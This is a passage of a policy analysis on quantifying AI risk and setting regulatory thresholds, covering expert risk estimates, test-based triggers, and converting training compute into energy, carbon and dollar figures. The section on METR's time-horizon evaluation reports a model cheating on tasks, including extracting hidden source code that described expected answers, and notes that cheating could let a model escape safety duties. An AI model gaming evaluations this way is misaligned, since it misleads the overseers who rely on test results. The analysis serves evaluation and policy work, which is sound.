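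An average of the two would match neither group's view. Murray and colleagues note that more hacking exercises wouldn't settle the disagreement, because both groups accepted the same test result but disagreed about what it means for real attacks. They recommend experiments that measure how much people achieve with and without a model.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine scenarios and two benchmarks. One scenario, ransomware against a small or medium-sized business, required 50 estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part worked only on that scenario. For the other scenarios, the researchers had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different security experts, and a human expert checked the results for implausible values.

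In the ransomware scenario, where human and simulated experts could be compared, their probabilities differed by 6% on average. The simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Because the factors are multiplied together, three quantities at half the human value would make the total an eighth as large. The two groups' figures for the total increase in risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The human experts also disagreed with each other, much more on quantities than on probabilities, and one gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third of the figure without it.

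In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of late 2025 increased the expected damage. In the other two, espionage by top-level state hackers and ransomware against large companies, it seemed to lower it. The simulated experts did suggest that AI tools could get in a skilled attacker's way, but part of the fall is an artefact. For quantities, the researchers calculate the mean from the lowest, most likely and highest values:

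mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose the baseline damage is most likely €4 million but could range from €1 million to €31 million, with a mean of €8 million. If a simulated expert keeps €4 million as the most likely value but narrows the range to between €2 million and €6 million, the mean halves to €4 million. The simulated experts often gave narrower ranges like this.

The benchmarks also suit some scenarios poorly. The largest increase from current AI was in phishing by amateurs, but neither benchmark tests whether a model can write a persuasive message. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions for now. They publish the numbers so that other experts can say which ones they dispute. This is a reasonable aim, because a rating such as "moderate" is too vague to dispute in the same way.

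### One model with three time horizons

Even before anyone estimates harm, the choice of scoring convention can change a test result by more than these experts disagreed. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

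| How METR counts cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all (attempts discarded) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, for the same model on the same tasks. The choice of figure also changes how the model ranks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts it roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would put it far ahead. A hypothetical rule triggered at 40 hours, one working week, would apply under two of the three conventions.

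Each convention depends on an assumption about what the model would have done if it hadn't cheated. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is sometimes false, so 11.3 hours is probably too low. Counting it as success treats finding the answer key as equal to doing the work. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that most affect the result, which is why the interval is so wide.

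The standard method gives a model a lower figure the more it cheats. This makes sense for someone who wants to know what work the model can do. But if the figure triggers safety duties, a model that cheats could escape duties that would apply to an equally capable model that doesn't. The ability to get around a test's rules is also a skill that a regulator might want to know about.

METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the general trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals and could not fully automate AI research. That seems sensible, but anyone applying a rule with a numerical trigger would have had to pick one of the three figures. The public also has limited means to check METR's judgement. OpenAI supplied some of the evidence and could legally block conclusions that depended on its confidential information, though METR reports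 that OpenAI's review didn't change the conclusions.

### From findings to duties

Three current instruments attach consequences to findings of this kind. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR refers to in its second version, is a company policy. The third is Executive Order 14409, signed by President Trump on 2 June 2026 and published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

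| Instrument | Who sets the trigger | What the trigger measures | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Each provider | Capabilities, and optionally risk estimates or other measures | If the risk is unacceptable, the provider has to reduce it, restrict the model or hold it back |
| Preparedness Framework, version 2 | OpenAI | Capabilities in biology and chemistry, hacking and AI self-improvement | "High" calls for safeguards before release, "Critical" also for safeguards during development |
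| Executive Order 14409 | Director of the National Security Agency | Hacking ability on a classified benchmark | The developer may give the government early access for up to 30 days |

The executive order sets the most official trigger but attaches the weakest consequence to it. Agencies have 60 days to develop the benchmark and decide at what level a model becomes a "covered frontier model". But developers take part voluntarily, and the order by its own terms can't be read as authorising a licence requirement for new models. Because the benchmark is classified, developers can't train their models to do well or badly on it. Nor can they work out for themselves where a model stands, although they can ask the government during development. Outsiders can't examine how test results determine which models are covered. The benchmark tests hacking, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would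 not be covered.

The European code can stop a release, but the provider chooses the risk levels it uses to judge its own model. The provider may also express a risk as a score, a matrix or a probability distribution, so from the same test results, one provider could report a "moderate" risk and another a 3% chance of €1 billion in damage. The AI Office would struggle to compare the two, and the first provider's matrix might have Cox's problem.

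OpenAI's levels don't include an estimate of harm, as is usual among developers. They follow an if-then rule in which the company applies safeguards Y if a model can do X. A company can do this without guessing how many criminals there are, but the rule doesn't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place. It also treats each ability separately, and Murray and colleagues warn that two abilities might be dangerous in combination even if each is below the level of concern.

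### Should rules set a limit on risk itself?

A numerical risk threshold would directly limit expected harm or the probability of harm. In aviation, for example, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures that would prevent a plane from continuing to fly and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight. SaferAI's researchers want AI regulators to be able to set comparable limits.

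They argue that the public cares about harm, and that a capability level is only a stand-in for it. A limit on estimated harm takes safeguards into account, because a better safeguard lowers the estimate even if the AI model's capability stays the same. It also lets a government compare AI with other dangers and makes mistakes visible. A forecast of "significantly higher risk" is compatible with almost any outcome, but if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its builders have to explain why.

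The case against using risk estimates is that nobody can yet make them well enough. Aircraft makers can test components and count failures across thousands of planes, but no such record exists for catastrophes caused by AI. A regulator would need about 30,000 years of observation without an event to show, from experience alone and with 95% confidence, that its yearly chance is below 1 in 10,000. The estimates therefore have to come from experts, and SaferAI's own studies show that experts can disagree widely. A company estimating the risk of its own product could also choose from many assumptions, each of which could look reasonable by itself.

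*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* proposes a compromise in which companies define an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would push risk above it, and base most decisions on tests for those capabilities. Risk estimates could guide decisions more directly as they become more reliable. Governments should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, since it is a political choice.

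The compromise leaves the uncertainty in place but moves it to an earlier stage. Suppose a regulator limits the expected damage in the invented model to €120 million a year, twice the level without AI. With the other factors unchanged, the limit is reached when the chance that the malware works rises from 25% to 50%. An AI model that can solve the fourth Cybench task is over the limit by group A's estimates, so solving that task would become the trigger, but the same model is far below the limit by group B's. Still, it is better for the regulator to argue over the estimates once, in public and before any particular AI model is involved, than with each developer just before a release.

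A regulator that preferred a direct limit would have to specify which estimate it applies to, because "no more than €500 million a year" could refer to the average, the middle estimate or the worst plausible case. If the limit were "no more than a 5% chance of exceeding €500 million", the invented model would meet it if its factors vary independently but not if they move together, so the rule would also have to specify which to assume.

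## Converting training compute into energy, carbon and money

A meter can record the electricity that a training run uses, but the AI Act also accepts an estimate. Annex XI, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". A provider that doesn't know the figure can estimate it from the computing it used, according to *Energy and resource efficiency* by the Bundesnetzagentur, the German network regulator. This estimate requires one set of conversion factors, and converting energy into carbon emissions requires another. Some legislators have also tried to convert computing into dollars.

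### What providers have to document

The Act doesn't specify how to make the estimate. Article 53(5) lets the Commission set out methods that allow for "comparable and verifiable documentation" through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 53.5*. Euronews (2024) reported a Commission official saying in November 2024 that a delegated act could follow once a method existed. The Commission appears not to have adopted one yet. In spring 2026 it was still asking developers for information, with answers due by 15 May, according to MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026). Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* reports that the answers will feed into a measurement framework and possibly an energy and emissions label for AI.

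For now, providers that follow the voluntary Code of Practice report the energy used for training in its *Model Documentation Form*. They give the figure in megawatt-hours, to at least two significant figures, and describe how they measured or estimated it. The AI Office and national authorities can request the figure, but the form doesn't require providers to give it to customers. If a provider can't estimate the figure because a cloud or hardware company withheld critical information, it can enter "N/A" and state what kind of information it lacks.

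Annex XI contains no such exception. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, complained to the EU's Ombudsman that the exemption violates the Act and makes the duty unenforceable (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*). The Commission had told the complainant that it could only judge the Code as a whole (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). When the Ombudswoman closed her inquiry in October 2026, she encouraged the Commission to fulfil the Act's aims, according to the headline of *Ombudswoman encourages Commission to fulfil AI Act objectives for energy consumption data* (European Ombudsman, 2026).

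The exemption also seems hard to justify in practice. A developer that rents chips can get the hours used from its bill and the chips' power rating from the manufacturer, so it can nearly always make a rough estimate of the energy used.

The AI Act sets no energy threshold for any duty, so an inaccurate factor for converting compute into energy can't change which duties apply to a model. It can still make the provider's documentation wrong, and the Commission can now fine the provider for that.

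### From operations to electricity

The conversion from operations to carbon has three steps:

chip energy = C ÷ (H × U ÷ W)

total energy = chip energy × PUE

emissions = total energy × F

C is the number of operations, H is the chip's peak speed in operations per second, U is the utilisation, and W is the chip's power in watts, or joules per second. H × U ÷ W is therefore the number of operations the chip performs per joule. PUE (power usage effectiveness) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity used by its computing equipment. F is the emission factor, the CO2e emitted per kilowatt-hour.

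Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual formula. An H100 has a rated power of 700 watts, so at 40% utilisation the first step gives

989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ÷ 700 = 5.65 × 10¹¹ operations per joule

3.8 × 10²⁵ ÷ (5.65 × 10¹¹) = 6.7 × 10¹³ joules, or about 19 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

The table repeats the calculation for Nvidia's previous-generation A100. The overhead of 1.1 and the emission factor of 400 grams are only examples.

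| | H100 | A100 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed at 16 bits, operations per second | 989 trillion | 312 trillion |
| Rated power | 700 watts | 400 watts |
| Operations per joule at 40% utilisation | 565 billion | 312 billion |
| Chip-hours needed | 26.7 million | 84.6 million |
| Chip energy | 18.7 GWh | 33.8 GWh |
| Total energy with a PUE of 1.1 | 20.5 GWh | 37.2 GWh |
| Emissions at 400 grams per kilowatt-hour | 8,200 tonnes | 14,900 tonnes |

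An A100 needs less power than an H100 but has to run more than three times as long, so it uses 81% more energy. This difference matters when analysts don't know which chip a developer used. Epoch AI explains that they sometimes have to infer the hardware from the institution and the year.

Meta's model card reports 30.84 million H100 GPU-hours for the 405B model, which comes to 21.6 GWh at 700 watts. The H100 estimate is therefore about 13% too low and the A100 estimate about 57% too high. Most people would accept a 13% error in an energy report. The H100 estimate is low because it assumes 40% utilisation, while Meta's hours imply about 35% for 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

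Someone who has the chip-hours doesn't need the utilisation at all. Dividing the hardware method's total, N × L × H × U for N chips and L seconds, by H × U ÷ W leaves

chip energy = N × L × W

So chip-hours are the better starting point for energy, even though the operation count is often better for a compute threshold. The form already collects them as "hardware days", but it requires only one significant figure. Its example of 4 × 10⁵ days on A100s plus 2 × 10⁵ days on H100s comes to 7.2 GWh at rated power, but the unrounded numbers could give anything from 5.9 to 8.5 GWh. An authority therefore couldn't use hardware days reported this way to check an energy figure with two significant figures.

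### The rest of the server and the building

Rated power is also a default value. A chip often draws less than its rating, especially while it waits for data, but its server also uses power for ordinary processors, memory, network cards and fans. Nvidia rates its DGX H100 server, which holds eight H100s, at up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate, Meta's chip-hours would come to 39 GWh instead of 21.6.

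PUE doesn't correct for this, because it is the ratio of the whole building's energy use to that of all its computing equipment. Multiplying the energy of the chips alone by PUE adds the building's cooling but leaves out the rest of the server. *AI, Climate, and Regulation* (2024), a legal analysis of the Act's energy duties, compares possible points for measuring consumption in a data centre and recommends the server level. A provider could then apply PUE to server energy, as intended.

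A PUE of 1.1 means that cooling, power conversion and other overheads add 10% to the energy used by the computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.5, the H100 estimate would rise from 20.5 to 28 GWh. Default PUE values should become less necessary in Europe, where the Commission published a rating scheme for data centres in September 2026. According to Mondaq's *Data Centres*, the scheme covers sites with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing power and includes PUE among its indicators, and the first labels are due by 15 August 2027. Parliament and the Council had two months to object before the regulation could enter into force.

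However, a low PUE doesn't prove that a site uses little electricity. If a site uses 10 megawatts for its servers and 2 for cooling, its PUE is 1.2. If the operator installs servers that need only 8 megawatts and the cooling stays the same, the PUE worsens to 1.25, even though the site uses a sixth less electricity.

### Two carbon figures for the same electricity

Meta's model card gives two figures for the 405B model's training emissions, 8,930 tonnes of CO2e and zero. Both follow the rules of the GHG Protocol, whose guidance on purchased electricity has required companies to report by two methods since 2015. The GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines the location-based method as using the average emissions of the grid where a company operates, and the market-based method as using the emissions of the electricity the company has contracted to buy.

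Dividing Meta's location-based emissions of 8,930 tonnes by 21.6 GWh gives 414 grams per kilowatt-hour. Meta states that it adjusted the power for overhead, so the real grid factor must be a little lower. At a PUE of 1.1, it would be 376 grams. Readers cannot separate the grid factor from the PUE using the published total, but they would need both to recalculate the emissions for another grid.

The location-based figure depends heavily on the grid that powers the run. The same 21.6 GWh would cause 1,080 tonnes of emissions on a grid that emits 50 grams per kilowatt-hour, as a mostly nuclear or hydroelectric grid might, and 15,120 tonnes on a coal-heavy grid that emits 700 grams per kilowatt-hour.

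Meta reports zero market-based emissions because it matched all its electricity use with renewable energy. Under current rules, a company can do this by buying certificates, each representing one megawatt-hour from a particular generator. The generator can be on another part of the grid and needn't produce the electricity when the company uses it, so a company can match the electricity its chips use at night with certificates from a solar farm.

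The location-based method doesn't count clean-energy purchases, so a developer that pays for a new wind farm reports the same emissions as an otherwise identical developer nearby that doesn't. The market-based method counts these purchases, but gives the same credit for a certificate from an old hydroelectric dam that would have run anyway. Like the EU's primary energy factor, neither method estimates how much the extra electricity demand added to emissions.

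### How the electricity rules may change

The GHG Protocol consulted on stricter rules between October 2025 and January 2026. Large organisations would have to match their electricity purchases to their consumption hour by hour and buy from places that could plausibly deliver the electricity to them. For unmatched consumption, a company would use a residual mix (the average of the electricity that nobody has claimed), or a fossil-fuel factor where no residual mix was available.

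In an invented example, a developer uses 21.6 GWh for training and buys solar certificates for the same amount. Only 40% of its consumption falls in hours when the solar farm produces enough to cover it. If certificates had to match consumption hour by hour, and unmatched electricity counted at 500 grams per kilowatt-hour, the developer's reported emissions would rise from zero to 6,480 tonnes.

| Rule | Electricity that counts as solar | Market-based emissions |
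|---|---|---|
| Current rules, annual matching | 21.6 GWh | 0 |
| Hourly matching | 8.6 GWh | 6,480 tonnes |
| Hourly matching, and the solar farm is too far away to deliver | 0 | 10,800 tonnes |

The last figure is higher than Meta's location-based one because the residual mix leaves out clean electricity that other customers have claimed. The draft would also change location-based figures by requiring companies to use the most precise emission factor for the place and time that is available free from a credible public source. A developer that trained mainly at night might then use a different factor from one that trained by day on the same grid.

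Companies with existing long-term contracts might not see such a change for years, because the draft included a clause to protect them. The draft also exempted organisations below a certain size from hourly matching.

The consultation drew nearly 1,100 responses, and support for hourly matching and deliverability was low. Companies, industry groups and consultants sent 62% of the responses. Companies and industry groups, which would bear most of the cost, opposed hourly matching most strongly, while NGOs and academics were divided on it. Opponents argued that contracts record who paid for electricity and needn't follow its physical path, and that stricter rules would discourage companies from buying clean power. Supporters replied that demand finances new clean capacity only if purchases match the time and place of use. Some also wanted to count only certificates from newer projects.

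The standard's board may keep both approaches. In an informal poll at its July 2026 meeting, a supermajority favoured developing two separate market-based measures, according to the minutes in GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). One would require power from new capacity, generated at the right time and place. The other would allow annual matching with wide geographic limits or none. The board has yet to decide whether companies would have to report both. If they did, the developer in the example could report 0 tonnes by one measure and up to 10,800 by the other, in addition to its location-based figure.

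That would make it harder to quote a single figure for a model, but readers could see which claim each figure supports. The GHG Protocol is merging its corporate standards with one from the International Organization for Standardization, and expects to hold the next consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publish in the last quarter of 2028 (GHG Protocol, 2026). It advises companies that want to start earlier to report grid emissions, market-based emissions and the effects of their climate projects separately, without subtracting one from another.

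The AI Act avoids the dispute because it does not require providers to report carbon emissions. The Green Software Foundation, which promotes its own carbon standard, notes that the Act requires providers to document energy use but not the emissions from using that energy or from making the hardware.

### What the calculation leaves out

An operation count made for a compute threshold is a poor basis for estimating energy use because it leaves out computing that used electricity, such as failed experiments and diagnostic tests. If that work took half as much computing as the final run, the electricity used to develop Llama 3.1 405B would rise from 21.6 to 32.4 GWh, while the operation count for the threshold would stay the same. Providers use the form to report energy "used for training", but it doesn't specify whether this includes experiments, so two careful providers could report different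 figures.

Recomputing activations can cause a smaller error. When a chip performs eight operations for every six that count, a developer might measure utilisation using all eight but divide only the six by that utilisation. This understates the energy by a quarter. Using the same six operations for both figures avoids the error.

Making the chips also causes emissions, and assigning a share of them to one run requires another default value, the chip's working life. Meta's 30.84 million chip-hours equal the full four-year lives of about 880 chips. If making each chip and its share of the server emitted half a tonne, a figure made up for illustration, the run's share would be 440 tonnes. That is 5% of Meta's location-based figure, but it would be the whole footprint if the market-based figure of zero were used instead. Assuming a two-year life would double the run's share. Electricity emission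 factors also leave out the minerals used in hardware and the water used for cooling, which *Misinformation by Omission* (2025), a paper calling for more environmental disclosure by AI developers, lists among the resources AI consumes.

Inference may well be the largest omission. Generating a token takes a third as many operations as training on one, so a dense model's inference compute equals its training compute once it has generated three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Llama 3.1 405B, trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, that is about 47 trillion tokens.

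Its energy use would probably reach that point much sooner. A chip that writes one token at a time spends long periods waiting for data from memory but still draws power. If utilisation fell from 40% to 5% and power stayed the same, each operation would take eight times as much energy, and 6 trillion tokens would be enough. *Energy Considerations of Large Language Model Inference and Efficiency Optimizations* tested different workloads, software and chips, and found that estimates based on operations or theoretical utilisation significantly understate real consumption.

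The Code's form covers the number of operations that a benchmark task takes, such as writing 100,000 tokens, but not the energy it uses. An authority that applied the training factor to that number would probably greatly underestimate the energy. Annex XI refers to the energy consumption "of the model", which could include its use, and *AI, Climate, and Regulation* proposes an interpretation that would bring inference back into the reporting duty. The practical objection, as with adding inference to training compute, is that the total would vary with use. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, describes the calculation for training as well understood and the one for inference as much more complex. It also says that outsiders still have to trust the developer's data on training.

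### Pricing compute in dollars

Some legislators have converted computing into money to exempt small developers from a rule. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have covered a model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. As in New York's early text, developers would have had to calculate the cost from the average market price of cloud computing, regardless of what they paid, so a company with its own chips would have faced the same test as one that rented them.

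The calculation is

cost = C ÷ (H × U × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

At 40% utilisation, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million H100 hours. That would cost $140 million at $2 an hour, which is above the bill's $100 million threshold, but just under $100 million at $1.40. Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for the same number of operations would also have left the model outside the bill. Rental prices differ between a spare chip for an afternoon and thousands reserved for a year, so the "average market price" could have decided whether the bill covered the model. The bill let the developer make a reasonable assessment of that price.

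DeepSeek used the same method to price V3's training at about $5.6 million, or $2 for each of 2.788 million chip-hours. That figure became famous as the cost of the model, although DeepSeek explained that it left out earlier research and experiments.

The amount of compute that a fixed dollar threshold buys also changes with prices. The next table starts at $2 per H100 hour and assumes, for illustration, that the price of an operation falls by 30% a year.

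| Years later | Cost of 10²⁶ operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Smallest run the bill would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $140 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | $98 million | 1.02 × 10²⁶ | 1.02 × 10²⁶ |
| 3 | $48 million | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | $24 million | 4.2 × 10²⁶ | 4.2 × 10²⁶ |

At first only the limit on operations matters, since any run above it costs more than $100 million. After a year the dollar limit determines which models are covered, and after five years a model would need more than four times as many operations as at first to be covered. SB 1047 would also have raised the $100 million limit each year with consumer prices. At 3% inflation, a model would need 4.9 × 10²⁶ operations after five years to be covered.

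Supporters of a dollar test can reply that this is its purpose, because a university that can afford 10²⁶ operations in five years shouldn't inherit duties written for the richest companies. The argument is good if the aim is to limit the burden on developers but weak if it is to catch dangerous models, because a model trained with 10²⁶ operations doesn't become safer when chips get cheaper. Better methods will probably make such a model more capable, so the threshold in operations would rise while the case for lowering it grew stronger. The bill would have let a state agency change the limit on operations from 2027, but the agency couldn't have used that power to cover models that cost less than $100 million. Newsom similarly objected in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones the bill covered.

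No AI law in force in the EU or California appears to use a compute cost, and New York's legislators removed one from the RAISE Act before it could take effect. The revenue threshold that California and New York use for their stricter duties is easier to apply, because a developer can take the figure from its accounts without assuming a chip, a utilisation or a rental price.

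## Setting, replacing and revising a default

Unlike revenue, which appears in a company's accounts, utilisation is known only if somebody measured it. To cover missing or untrustworthy measurements, a rule's drafters can fix one value for everyone, offer a default that a company may replace with its own measurement, or ask for a range. They also have to decide who may change a figure later. That question has led to a dispute of almost two years in the EU over the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

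### Three designs for one unknown

Suppose two developers each rent enough chip time for 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations at peak speed. One achieves a utilisation of 58% and the other 35%. Under each design, they would report these totals:

| Design | Developer at 58% | Developer at 35% |
|---|---|---|
| True total, for comparison | 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fixed value of 50% | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
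| Default of 50% that a measurement can replace | 9.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP (keeps the default) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (measures) |
| Range, assuming a utilisation of 20 to 60% | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.08 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

With a fixed value, both developers report the same figure, although one did two-thirds more training than the other. The figure is 14% too low for the developer that trained more and 43% too high for the other. The main advantage of a fixed value is that neither developer can lower its figure by choosing a convenient method. But if a developer uses its chips more efficiently, the additional operations are left out of its total, which is a serious flaw in a rule that uses compute as a sign of capability.

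A range shows how uncertain an estimate is, but here the threshold falls inside it, so the rule has to specify which end counts. Neither developer has duties if the lower end counts, while both do if the upper end counts. In the second case, the less efficient developer has a reason to measure its utilisation, because logs showing a figure between 33 and 37% would narrow its range to 5.9–6.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well below the threshold. The more efficient developer would gain nothing by measuring. A range whose upper end triggers duties therefore works much like a replaceable default of 60%, except that the regulator also learns how uncertain each figure is.

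The EU asks for a single estimate with a 30% margin. The European Commission wants notifications to give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. With that margin, the true total could be anywhere from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the second digit means very little. Providers already have to document their uncertainties, so stating the range as well would take almost no extra work.

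### Who keeps the default

In the example, the more efficient developer keeps the default and the less efficient one measures, because each choice gives that developer a lower total. If every developer chooses this way, all the errors will understate developers' totals.

How much this matters depends on where the default is. Suppose that utilisation is spread evenly over the range that Erben and colleagues consider typical, 20 to 60%, so that the average is 40%. With a default of 50%, three-quarters of developers are below it and report their true totals. The rest average 55% but report 50%. The average utilisation in the reports is then

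0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 50% = 38.75%

which makes the combined total about 3% too low. A lower default would do far more damage:

| Default utilisation | Developers who keep it | Shortfall in the combined total | Largest shortfall for one developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 75% | 28% | 50% |
| 40% | 50% | 12.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% | 3% | 17% |
| 60% | None | None | None |

A fixed value of 50% would make the combined total 25% too high, and the figure for a developer at 20% would be two and a half times the true one. Letting developers replace the default introduces a bias but removes much larger errors.

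However, the average understates the problem for a threshold. Developers have a strong reason to care which value they use only when their total is just above 10²⁵ FLOP. With a default of 50%, a run with a true total of up to 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be reported as below the threshold. The discrepancy would fall within the Commission's error margin, because the true total would be at most 20% above the reported one.

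The Commission doesn't entitle developers to assume 50% utilization, so a developer that knows it reached 58% should use 58%. A developer could avoid finding out its utilization, but this is unlikely for a company that spends millions on chips and wants to use them well. Providers probably have more leeway in choosing freely between chip-hours and the parameter formula, since the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average.

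### Setting the default high on purpose

The obvious remedy is a default so unfavourable that nearly everyone would rather measure. The EU has tried this with imports. Importers of steel, aluminium, cement and some other goods owe a carbon charge on what they have brought in since January 2026. They can base the charge on the factory's actual emissions if an accredited verifier has checked them. Otherwise they use a default, which is the exporting country's average emissions per tonne of that product plus a mark-up. Under rules the Commission adopted in December 2025, the mark-up for most goods is 10% for 2026, 20% for 2027 and 30% from 2028, but for fertilisers it is only 1%.

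A hypothetical country can help show whether mark-ups of this size would work. Its steel plants' emissions are spread evenly between 1.5 and 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, with an average of 2.0. Each plant uses the lower of its own figure and the default.

| Mark-up | Default, tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel | Plants that keep the default | Shortfall in reported emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
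| None | 2.00 | 50% | 6.3% |
| 1% | 2.02 | 48% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 2.20 | 30% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.40 | 10% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 2.60 | None | None |

In this country, the mark-up eliminates the bias by 2028. A 1% mark-up has almost no effect. The mark-up needed depends on the spread between plants, which can't be worked out from the average. If the plants ranged from 1 to 3 tonnes, a fifth of them would still use the default even with a 30% mark-up, and reported emissions would be 2% too low.

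The default disadvantages producers who can't measure their emissions. From 2028, a clean plant that emits 1.6 tonnes but can't afford a verifier would count as emitting 2.6, over 60% more than it does. Small exporters are more likely than large ones to be in this position, and they aren't necessarily dirtier.

That objection is weaker for training compute, because a developer near 10²⁵ FLOP almost certainly has the logs it needs. In the hypothetical range of 20 to 60%, the Commission's 50% is already 25% above the average, and removing the remaining bias would require a default of 60%, which is 50% above the average. But the border mechanism also depends on verifiers, whereas nobody has to check a provider's utilisation before it reports its compute. A higher default would therefore lead more providers to measure without making their measurements trustworthy. A provider close to the threshold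 would presumably choose the lower of two defensible figures, such as DeepSeek's 39 and 44% for V3. An outside check on the measurement would probably do more good than a higher default.

The objection applies more strongly to the EU's strict default for companies that modify a model without knowing the original's training compute, because they can't measure someone else's training run.

### Contesting the conclusion

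Article 52(2) of the AI Act lets a provider dispute the presumption that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. This resembles replacing a default, but it happens after training compute has been calculated. The provider accepts the compute figure, whereas a developer that replaces a default utilisation with its own measurement of 35% corrects that figure.

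The European Commission expects such a provider to submit benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished. It also strongly advises providers to describe anything else that affects capability, such as architecture, parameter count, data curation and the tools the model will use. The Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider should have an easier case with a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP than with one at 5 × 10²⁵. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, which is a demanding standard.

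A provider can't avoid classification by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe. In the Commission's view, a model with safeguards still poses the risk they are meant to reduce, and a provider can use them only to meet its duties. If the Commission intends to reject a provider's arguments against classification, the provider sees a draft decision and can respond. If the Commission accepts them, the provider must notify it again when any of the facts behind them changes substantially.

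The case is hard to prove because providers submit their arguments with the notification, which may be due before the main training run starts. Erben and colleagues point out that the model doesn't exist yet at that stage. The provider can compare its design with existing models or extrapolate from smaller runs, but such forecasts are more reliable for loss than for particular abilities. The Commission will therefore often have to base its decision on predictions made by the company that benefits from them.

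The same selection problem arises here, since only providers with something to gain will contest the presumption. No company with a strong model below 10²⁵ FLOP will volunteer for more duties, but the Commission can designate such a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

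These two procedures can correct individual errors in either direction, but the level of the threshold determines who has to do the work. If it is low, many providers have to show that their models are unremarkable. The Commission has more to do if the threshold is high, because it must find the dangerous models below it and make the case against each one. Providers know far more about their own models than the Commission does, which is an argument for a low threshold that companies can easily contest. The argument is weaker for a small company, which may find it cheaper to keep its models below the threshold than to pay for lawyers and tests.

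### Who can change which figure

The figures in AI rules differ greatly in how easily an authority can revise them.

| Figure | Who can change it | Procedure |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold for systemic risk, 10²⁵ FLOP | European Commission | Delegated act, which Parliament or the Council can block |
| EU criterion of 10²³ FLOP, the factor of six, the 30% margin, the list of activities that count | European Commission | New guidelines, without a vote in Parliament or the Council |
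| California's 10²⁶ operations | State legislature | New statute, informed by a yearly recommendation from the Department of Technology |
| US export limits in TPP | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) | Federal rule, which can take effect before the public comments |

The Commission consults experts from the member states before it adopts a delegated act. Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. Article 51(3), as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, also lets the Commission supplement the threshold with benchmarks and other indicators.

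Guidelines are much easier to change. Orrick's comparison of the two versions shows that the consultation draft of April 2025 proposed 10²² FLOP as the criterion for a general-purpose model, while the final text of July 2025 has 10²³. The European Commission explains in a footnote that it left out several of the draft's reference models that had taken less than 10²³ FLOP to train. Academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research, so the Commission decided they weren't representative of the models the Act should cover. Changing a few examples was enough to raise the threshold tenfold in less than three months. The Commission can amend or withdraw the guidelines whenever it considers this necessary.

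The guidelines also specify which operations count, so the Commission could change which models exceed the 10²⁵ threshold without a delegated act to amend the number itself. For example, it could start counting the compute used to train a distilled model's parent, which would put the student model in the earlier example well above the threshold. Providers could resist such a change, since the guidelines don't bind them.

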